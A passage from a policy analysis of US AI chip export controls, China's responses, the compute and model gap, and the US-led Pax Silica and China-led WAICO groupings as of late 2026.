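The exporter also had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A Chinese buyer therefore had to let a foreign government see part of its customer list.

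### Foreign-made chips

American law would not normally apply to a sale from Taiwan to China, but the foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* sets two tests for advanced computing goods. One covers what the item is, including how it was made, and the other covers where it is going. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so few leading chips fall outside the foreign direct product rule. Farrell and Newman describe this kind of legal power over a hub.

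The rule also covers chip designs. A Chinese company that designs a restricted chip with American software needs a licence to send the design to TSMC for manufacture, but TSMC cannot easily calculate a chip's TPP from the design and has mostly had to trust its customers. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Since January 2025, BIS has required manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is in the strictest category unless, for instance, an approved designer vouches for its scores or it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

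### Barred companies

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that need a licence even for goods that other buyers in the same country can buy without one. In October 2023 it added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries. Foundries anywhere then needed a licence to make advanced chips for them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes.

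A company on the restricted list can set up a new company under another name. In September 2025 BIS responded by extending the list to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, which would have added thousands of businesses. Six weeks later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a truce with China.

### Enforcement

Exporters do most of the checking themselves. They break the law if they sell despite knowing that a violation is likely, and CSET points out that if one employee knows, the whole company legally counts as knowing. This encourages large firms to be careful, but it does less to stop small resellers, which can buy servers in one country, ship them to another and close down before anyone investigates.

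US prosecutors have charged people with trying to smuggle H100s and H200s into China. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which suggests that most shipments got through. Enforcement also depends on the government's priorities. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. In November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

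### From the 2022 rule to the diffusion rule

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, added a test of performance density (processing power relative to chip area), and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

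In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a plan for the whole world, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. It had three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s, and companies that met American security standards could get more.
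- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing.

Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel were all in the middle tier. The rule, which split EU members between tiers, would have let Washington ration these countries' access to compute. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The replacement it promised took another 18 months to appear. In the meantime, it was unclear which parts of the old rule were still valid, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

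### The H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, even though the chip was below the published thresholds. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China's government then told Chinese companies not to buy H20s and to use Huawei's chips instead. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* reports that some experts saw this instruction as a tactic to get better chips.

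In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The January 2026 rule set the conditions, and the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff. Kessler defended the policy in a BIS statement, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

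In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This time China was the main obstacle, because it required its own import licences. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States was thought to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

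Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's forecasts no longer include these sales. The announcement came the week after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang had long opposed conceding the Chinese market and called doing so "a disservice to our country".

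### The position in December 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses a gap that CSET had identified three years earlier. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in someone else's data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know a chip will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

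The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks sellers there may divert them to China. American-owned buyers in those countries are mostly exempt. The rule also formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule. The change greatly extends existing restrictions, although BIS (2026) presents it as closing a loophole in them. In addition to where a chip is going, BIS now considers whom it will serve for as long as it runs.

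### Controls on models

Unlike chips, which pass through customs, a model can reach a foreign user in seconds. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover open-weight models because they were already public. The November 2026 rule removed that licence requirement.

In June 2026 the US government tried a more direct method, ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody, which was the surest way to comply. The provider of an online service usually knows roughly where its customers are and who pays, but not the citizenship of each person using an account. A company's subscription might cover Americans and foreigners in the same office, and under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country has long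 counted as an export.

The episode shows that nationality is a poor test for deciding who can use software. Chip rules mostly apply to a few large companies, which can hire lawyers and keep records, while a popular model has millions of users. Anthropic has since released newer models to the public, but foreign businesses have learned that an American order can interrupt a service they rely on, even if their government is a US ally.

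### China's counter-measures

China has built its own system of export controls, based on its role as a supplier of raw materials for AI hardware. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford and Suzuki had paused production of some cars. In October 2025, shortly after BIS extended its Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign goods, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. A product made anywhere would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, and China would review applications involving advanced chips individually.

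Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April ones, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List for the same period.

China has reportedly also considered limiting foreign access to its own models. That would be a sharp change, because its companies have won users abroad with open-weight models. Limits would affect only future releases, but they could hurt developing countries that chose Chinese models partly to avoid depending on American permission.

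### How much compute has China lost?

No one can observe how many chips China would have bought without export controls, so estimates of the controls' effect depend on assumptions. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) compared possible policies for 2026 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* They expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China that year with no US chip exports and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

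The range is wide because Chinese demand is uncertain, as is how much American companies will use a fast 4-bit mode that only newer chips have. The low figure for China also assumes that smuggling stops. Khan and colleagues work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that has argued against the sales, but even by their most cautious estimates, a complete ban would deny China most of the compute it could otherwise buy.

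Actual sales were small by comparison. If Nvidia's chips cost about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought around 80,000, roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Better enforcement might therefore have made more difference than the argument over H200 licences. Chinese companies have also rented compute abroad, so the number of chips inside China understates the computing power they can use.

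China's own chips cannot yet fill the gap. Khan and colleagues estimate Huawei's output at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, if the United States and its allies keep restricting chipmaking machines. Huawei does not plan to match the H200, which Nvidia released in 2024, until late 2027 at the earliest. James reports that Chinese chips now dominate the Chinese market, but foreign suppliers can barely enter it, so Huawei can lead and still fall well short of demand.

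### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between models is much narrower than the gap in compute. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in October for cybersecurity, which has military uses.

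Both comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, which correspond only roughly to Chinese and American models. They also leave out the stronger models that leading American companies have built but not released. Even so, China has stayed within about half a year of the leaders with a small fraction of the world's compute.

Part of the explanation may be distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of copying American models this way on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.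 One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, chip controls are restricting the wrong thing, because a developer that distills a rival's model needs access to that model but far less compute than the company that trained it. But a developer that learns from a stronger model's answers tends to stay behind that model, so distillation better explains how a developer could follow a rival closely than how it could overtake one. Chinese researchers have also found ways to use scarce chips efficiently, and BIS cannot stop published ideas from crossing borders.

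Benchmarks also don't measure how much work a country's models do, which depends on compute. A company needs chips to serve each customer and run each AI agent, so a country with fewer chips can get much less work out of equally good models. By that measure, the controls probably matter more than a gap of three months suggests.

### The case that controls buy time and bargaining power

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead in compute lets American companies train better models, try more experiments and run more agents, and that even a few months' lead matters when AI is improving quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes this case for keeping the controls, citing Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Sales to China can also reduce American supply. The Institute for Progress estimates that, if memory chips are scarce, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.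 American buyers would then lose 1.7 times the processing power that China gained.

The best reply is that China has nearly kept up anyway, and that a few extra months are useful only if they go into work such as testing models and securing them against theft. Companies under commercial pressure may instead use them to build more powerful models. The controls' effect on China's military, their original target, is even harder to assess. CSET called it an open question in 2023, and the public evidence since then is mostly about commercial models.

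Supporters can answer that without the controls, Chinese companies might have matched or overtaken American ones. That is plausible, given how well Chinese companies have done with limited access to advanced chips, but nobody can measure it. The controls also can't explain the whole American lead, since the United States was ahead in AI before 2022.

Export controls also give the United States something to trade. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions in exchange for chips, and in the 2025 truce, the United States and China each eased controls in return for the other doing the same. But China had as much to trade, and the two sides mainly withdrew threats they had recently made. Bargaining also weakens the security argument for controls. Charging a 25% fee on H200 sales to China does not reduce any danger the chips pose, and allowing the sales makes the earlier ban harder to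 justify to allies who had to enforce it.

### The case that controls speed substitution and erode trust

Critics say that the controls push customers towards substitutes, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts. Opponents warned of this as early as the comments on the 2022 rule, in which a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Every chip that Huawei sells in place of Nvidia's earns Huawei revenue and gives programmers a reason to write software for its systems. Over a decade, the United States could lose the chokepoint as a result.

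China's behaviour in 2025 and 2026 is the strongest evidence on the other side. When Washington allowed H20 and then H200 sales, Beijing discouraged or rationed purchases to protect its own industry. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the Chinese government would keep up demand for domestic chips whatever the United States did. They also argue that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet that demand, so imports would add to China's compute without displacing much of its production.

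This reply is convincing about the next few years but less so about how China reached this point. The Chinese government already wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, but private companies were happy to buy from Nvidia until American restrictions on ZTE, Huawei and then AI chips made the goal urgent for them too. The controls may well have sped up China's shift to domestic suppliers, but easing them now would probably not slow it much, because Chinese buyers would still have to plan for the restrictions coming back.

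Trust is the larger concern for countries that the controls do not target. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a government planning a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil would have seen the United States announce quotas, drop them, leave the rules unclear for 18 months, and then require a licence. Morrison Foerster says the November rule's claims about whether some earlier deployments were legal are open to dispute. Companies that thought they had complied may now be unsure.

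Defenders of the controls can reply that most of this damage comes from changing the rules so often. A stable system that quickly approved trustworthy buyers would lose much less goodwill, and smuggling through third countries is real enough to justify some checks. Chip buyers also have few alternatives, since Huawei has hardly any advanced chips to spare for export. AI models are easier to replace, because a business that fears another suspension like the one in June 2026 can already download a Chinese model that is a few months behind and run it on its own computers.

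## What do the US-led and Chinese-led groupings offer and demand?

The US-led Pax Silica mainly offers its members help with buying American AI products and a place in the supply chains behind them. WAICO, which China proposed and hosts, offers developing countries training, common technical standards and a say in how the world governs AI. On paper, neither asks much of its members. Pax Silica's members have signed statements of intent, and China's public summary of the WAICO agreement lists no specific duties. But Pax Silica has started to ask more of an inner group of ten members, and WAICO is still being set up.

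### The Pax Silica Declaration

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 with a short declaration, which Japan published alongside the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. The declaration covers the whole AI stack, from minerals and energy to frontier models and applications. The signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and overcapacity, strengthen investment screening, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across every layer of the stack.

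The declaration reads as a statement of intent, since its signatories "seek", "encourage" and "intend", where a treaty would normally use "shall". It creates no secretariat, budget, voting system or penalties. It has no withdrawal procedure, though signatories would have little need for one. It also has no exclusivity condition, but a draft US letter on exclusivity suggests that the US has considered one.

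NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a harsher version of the text, which commits signatories to "deploy only trusted information networks", free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". That wording would have caused difficulty for a government that let a Chinese company build its mobile network. Japan's copy omits "only" and the reference to countries of concern, and the Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* matches Japan's. Neither version names China. The milder version is much easier for a country that buys Chinese equipment to sign, which may help explain how the grouping grew so fast.

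### From seven signatories to 25

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the US think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed Pax Silica in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands and the UAE took part in the first summit but signed later. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February.

The largest expansion came at a second summit in June. Ten countries joined that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) put the total at 24, and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest, and its unusual diplomatic status makes it easy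 to include or exclude from a count.

The European Commission signed for the EU. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), argues that the initiative will make chip supply chains more resilient and contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", which generally means relying less on foreign technology. Bean, a supporter of Pax Silica at the think tank ORF America, believes the United States wants to keep its partners out of a "digital sovereignty trap". Europe and the United States can both sign because the declaration does not specify whose technology is trustworthy. They would find it harder to agree on which cloud provider a European ministry should use.

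### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate document on AI policy, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, so 35 is not the number of Pax Silica members.

Japan published the text as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It has three priorities. The first is "pro-innovation regulation", meaning rules that encourage investment and let companies test and deploy AI. The second is joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and signatories will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". The third is private investment, including in data centres and in open and closed models.

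MLex describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But the statement doesn't require anyone to repeal a law, and a government with strict rules could argue that its rules promote innovation by making customers trust the products. Neither this statement nor the Pax Silica Declaration contains the word "safety". When The National asked Helberg about danger, he mentioned threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security.

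In the same month as the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. A State Department representative told The National that dominating a technology and protecting it "are not mutually exclusive". Both aims may make sense for the United States, but the order was a reminder to partners deciding whether to rely on American models that the promise of access is only a promise to try to provide it.

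### What Pax Silica's members get

Pax Silica members will get "concierge" services to help them buy American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The service complements a US Commerce Department programme that promotes packages of American chips, data centres and models. Some companies had suggested letting trusted foreign suppliers join the consortia that offer these packages, but the Atlantic Council found that non-US firms appeared to be ineligible. In February 2026 the White House announced another scheme to integrate partner countries' companies with American AI. Its success matters a great deal to members with their own chip or software industries, because without it membership would mostly help them buy American products.

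Pax Pass is a planned scheme to speed up members' qualifying shipments of valuable AI goods through Panama. A digital platform would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify each shipment cryptographically, and use AI to estimate its risk. Customs officers would still make the decisions under national law.

The scheme would also produce a detailed record of who ships what to whom. Bean sees this as an advantage because it could help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. It is also an example of Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect", and members whose companies trade with China may be less enthusiastic about it. Countries may not need to join Pax Silica to take part. Bean reports that the second phase includes Indonesia, which has not joined and is a founder of WAICO.

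In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article on the small US news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that its search of public records did not establish how much of the sum Congress had approved or the department had paid out.

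Pax Pass was at a similar stage. The State Department invited applications for grants of up to $50 million on 12 August 2026 and closed the competition eight days later. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a winner. (Bean gives the request to Congress as $50 billion, a thousand times the limit on a single grant, which looks like a slip.)

Even if the $250 million arrives, it is small for this industry and would not buy two of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The fund therefore depends on attracting other investors, and Bean mentions SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. He also lists a training programme with Stanford University and a proposed industrial park in the Philippines, but notes that companies had yet to finalise their role in the park.

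Pax Silica membership does not guarantee easier access to advanced chips, which would be its most valuable benefit. Singapore was a founding signatory and signed a further Pax Silica declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the new US chip rule imposed the same licence requirement on Singapore as on Brazil and Indonesia, both members of WAICO. The UAE has better access, but it got its chips by accepting American conditions in a separate bilateral deal.

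### The San Francisco Declaration

The November document is called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Only ten countries signed it: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Its demands on signatories are greater than those of the first declaration (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026).

The ten agreed on a common way to identify what needs protection. One category is sensitive technologies, including goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and data systems. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules protecting both. It also proposes five working groups:

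- policies that favour innovation,
- the use of AI in important industries,
- cooperation on supply chains,
- secure hubs for supply chains, and
- security and resilience.

The signatories call themselves "aligned partners", which sounds more like a bloc than anything in the original text. But a shared understanding of which technologies are sensitive is much weaker than CoCom's agreed lists and vetoes, so for now the San Francisco Declaration is closer to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

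Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 by requiring little of them, and when the United States wanted more it turned to a smaller group of ten, as the theory of small clubs would predict. The ten can coordinate policy on ports and data centres, but they can't control the supply of advanced chips by themselves because they don't include the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based.

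### The WAICO agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and President Xi Jinping announced its establishment the next day. Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, the agreement creates an international organisation with a permanent seat, also in Shanghai.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony* (2026), WAICO is independent under the agreement, follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and aims to steer AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". It operates by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. The RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, adds in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making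 AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software.

The ministry's summary gives no voting rule, budget, list of duties or procedure for leaving, so it is unclear how much power each member has. These details matter more for an organisation than for a declaration. A group of small states could outvote China if members vote equally, but China would probably dominate if votes follow contributions, since it is by far the largest economy among the known members.

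The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier organisation that China proposed, shows how much can depend on such terms. The bank is based in Beijing, and its members' votes depend mainly on the capital they contribute. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. Britain, Germany and Australia still joined, over American objections, because the bank offered them shares, seats on its board and a say in its loans.

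According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more states signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

A state usually signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and is bound by it once it ratifies. China became the first founder to ratify the WAICO agreement in early November 2026, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. Such agreements normally need several ratifications to take effect (the investment bank's needed ten), so WAICO's was probably not yet in force in early December.

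The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is not yet fully working. After China ratified it, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it would now promote WAICO's "physical operation", with a focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*).

### What China offers

China announced its most concrete offers at the conference where WAICO began. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, Xi promised:

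- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years,
- AI cooperation centres with regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and
- a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather, for use in 30 countries.

The training is useful but small in scale. If 1,000 places a year were split evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight. A few trained officials could still help a small government considerably if it has nobody who can judge an AI contract.

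China made these promises to developing countries in general, and many of the countries in those regional groupings have not joined WAICO. Open-weight models are probably China's most valuable contribution, and a government can download them without joining anything. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, praised China's open-source models at the conference and called openness essential for access. In Nordhaus's terms, WAICO therefore has little it can withhold from outsiders.

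Many developing countries also need computing power. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked the conference for wider access to both advanced models and computing power. China is short of advanced chips itself, so it can provide models more easily than computing power. A government could run a Chinese model on American chips, but then it would depend on both China and the United States.

The main benefit reserved for members is a say in WAICO's decisions. Founding members can help write its standards and choose its priorities, and some may host a regional office. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groupings, has offered to host one for Central Asia. Poorer countries have had little say in most discussions of AI, so membership could be useful to them even before WAICO has much money to spend.

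### Do members share a political system?

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, publishes one of the most widely used classifications of political systems. It divides autocracies into closed ones, which do not let voters choose the government or legislature in multi-party elections, and electoral ones, which hold such elections but not freely or fairly enough to count as democracies. It divides democracies into electoral and liberal ones, depending on how well courts, parliament and the law protect citizens' rights. The table merges the two kinds of democracy into one category and the two kinds of autocracy into another.

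The table uses V-Dem's categories for 2024. The Pax Silica column covers the members The National listed in June 2026. The WAICO column covers founders named in official statements and news reports, including AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
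|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 14: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, United States | 2: Brazil, Indonesia |
| Autocracies | 6: India, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, UAE | 20: Belarus, Cameroon, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Georgia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam |
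| Not rated | The EU, which is not a state | 2: Brunei, Dominica |

Some of these ratings are debatable. India's government rejects V-Dem's rating of the country as an electoral autocracy, and other indexes rate it a flawed democracy. Indonesia and the Philippines are near the line between democracy and autocracy, so another year's data could change either rating. Counting India and the Philippines as democracies would give Pax Silica 16 democracies and 4 autocracies.

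The lists are also incomplete, but the missing countries could not change the finding that most Pax Silica signatories are democracies and most WAICO founders are not. The table omits four or five of Pax Silica's signatories. If all of them were autocracies, democracies would still be a majority. The table also omits 14 of WAICO's 38 founders, most of them African or Asian. Even if all 14 and Dominica were democracies, only 17 of the 38 founders would be democracies.

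Pax Silica includes both democracies and autocracies. Qatar and the UAE, both closed autocracies ruled by monarchs, belong to its inner group. V-Dem rates four of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration as autocracies, a larger share than in the wider membership. A coalition limited to democracies would exclude some of the partners Washington has worked with most closely.

What countries can supply explains Pax Silica's membership better than their political systems do. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make chips or the machines and materials for them. Qatar and the UAE have capital and energy, Argentina has lithium, and Kazakhstan has a wide range of minerals. Pax Silica's texts refer to "trusted" partners and fair markets, and its founding declaration does not mention democracy.

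WAICO is closer to being a group of states with similar political systems. Only two of the 22 founders rated by V-Dem are democracies. About 11 would be if political system made no difference to who joined, since V-Dem's 2024 data count 91 autocracies and 88 democracies worldwide. But autocracies may have joined for reasons other than their political system. China aims WAICO at developing countries, where autocracy is more common, and many of the founders already had close ties with Beijing. The autocracies also differ too much to agree easily on a common political model. Vietnam is communist, Iran is an Islamic republic, and Serbia holds competitive but unfair elections.

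Brazil is the best evidence that WAICO has some appeal beyond autocracies, because it is a large democracy and sent a cabinet minister, Esther Dweck, to the signing. Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, has long avoided choosing between great powers. Neither country is likely to see membership as a promise of loyalty to China.

### Does Pax Silica add anything to existing deals?

Much of the work Pax Silica covers began before it launched. The United States and Japan had already signed memorandums on critical minerals and technology, according to their joint statement on the eve of the launch. An earlier American initiative, the Minerals Security Partnership, covered some of the same supply chains, and the United States replaced it with FORGE in February 2026. The United States also had a separate AI partnership with the UAE.

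Bean defends the grouping by arguing that no country, including the United States, can secure the AI supply chain alone. He likes its flexibility, since the general declaration brings everyone together and individual agreements then draw on each partner's strengths. A minerals producer and a chipmaker can both join without taking on the same duties. But this flexibility also leaves most of the substance to the individual agreements, which the United States could have negotiated without the grouping.

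He acknowledged the common criticisms that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused, too centred on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. He also accepted that it had produced few tangible results by the summer of 2026, and he wanted firm investments, minerals contracts or money from Congress by its first anniversary in December. The San Francisco Declaration made the plans more specific but provided none of these.

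So far, Pax Silica has mainly added a forum where suppliers from different layers of the stack can meet. A chipmaker in South Korea may depend on minerals from one country, gas from another and a shipping route through a third, and separate two-country deals can easily miss a weak point they all share. Pax Silica's working groups could find such weak points and agree on backup suppliers, if governments staff the groups and share information that companies prefer to keep secret.

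China's complaint, by contrast, is about being excluded. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose their companies customers. According to LatestLY, the US State Department had already said when the grouping began that it was "not about isolating others".

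The newspaper has a point about cost, since a second supplier is usually more expensive than the first, or companies would already be using it. But members may reasonably pay extra as insurance, especially since China's restrictions on rare earths stopped some car production in 2025. The claim that Pax Silica excludes China is harder to support, because its published terms don't prevent any member from trading with Chinese companies. American export controls do far more to exclude China, and they would exist without Pax Silica.

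A fairer criticism is that members may be helping to create a new dependence. An event at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, presented Pax Silica together with "America's strategy to win the global AI race". A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of what India stands to gain cites some commentators who call the grouping a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A member that replaces a Chinese supplier with an American one depends less on China but more on the United States. This matters less if the member can also sell something that the United States needs.

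### Is WAICO an open body or a second bloc?

China has consistently described WAICO as open. When Li proposed it, Chinese Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Official statements repeated the invitation in June 2026 (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026) and again after China's ratification in November.

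Supporters see WAICO as a correction to a system in which a few rich countries and companies make the decisions. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, argues in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that the era of "unilateral governance" is giving way to something more representative. Guterres told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. Kazakhstan's president thought it could become a leading institution.

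Guterres's presence gave WAICO some standing, but WAICO is outside the UN system, where every state already has a seat. Guterres also used his speech to promote the UN's own training network and a planned fund for AI development. A sceptic could reasonably ask why a country that wants universal governance needs a new organisation in Shanghai. China might reply that UN negotiations are slow and that the US has also built a grouping outside the UN. That is a fair defence of working with willing partners, but it gives less support to the claim that WAICO represents the whole world, since no G7 country has joined.

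An organisation with open membership can still serve one member's interests. WAICO plans to harmonise technical standards, and China will host it and probably supply much of the expertise. If the standards suit Chinese models and cloud systems, buying from anyone else could become expensive for members, even if no rule forbids it. The AI Opportunity Statement's plan to export a common stack raises a similar concern. In both cases, years of ordinary purchases could tie a country to one side without a formal pledge of loyalty.

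For now, WAICO looks more like an open organisation with a narrow membership than a bloc. China leads it, but its public terms don't require members to support Chinese positions or avoid American technology. Its voting rules would be better evidence of openness than its invitations. If other members could overrule China on standards, WAICO's claim to be open would be much more convincing, and more democracies would have a reason to join.

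## Can a state belong to both sides at once?

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and still belonged to both in early December. Other states work with both the United States and China less formally, by signing with one and continuing to trade with the other. This is fairly easy with minerals and open-weight models but much harder with advanced chips, because the United States can refuse a licence to any buyer whose links with China worry it.

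### What a multi-aligned state needs

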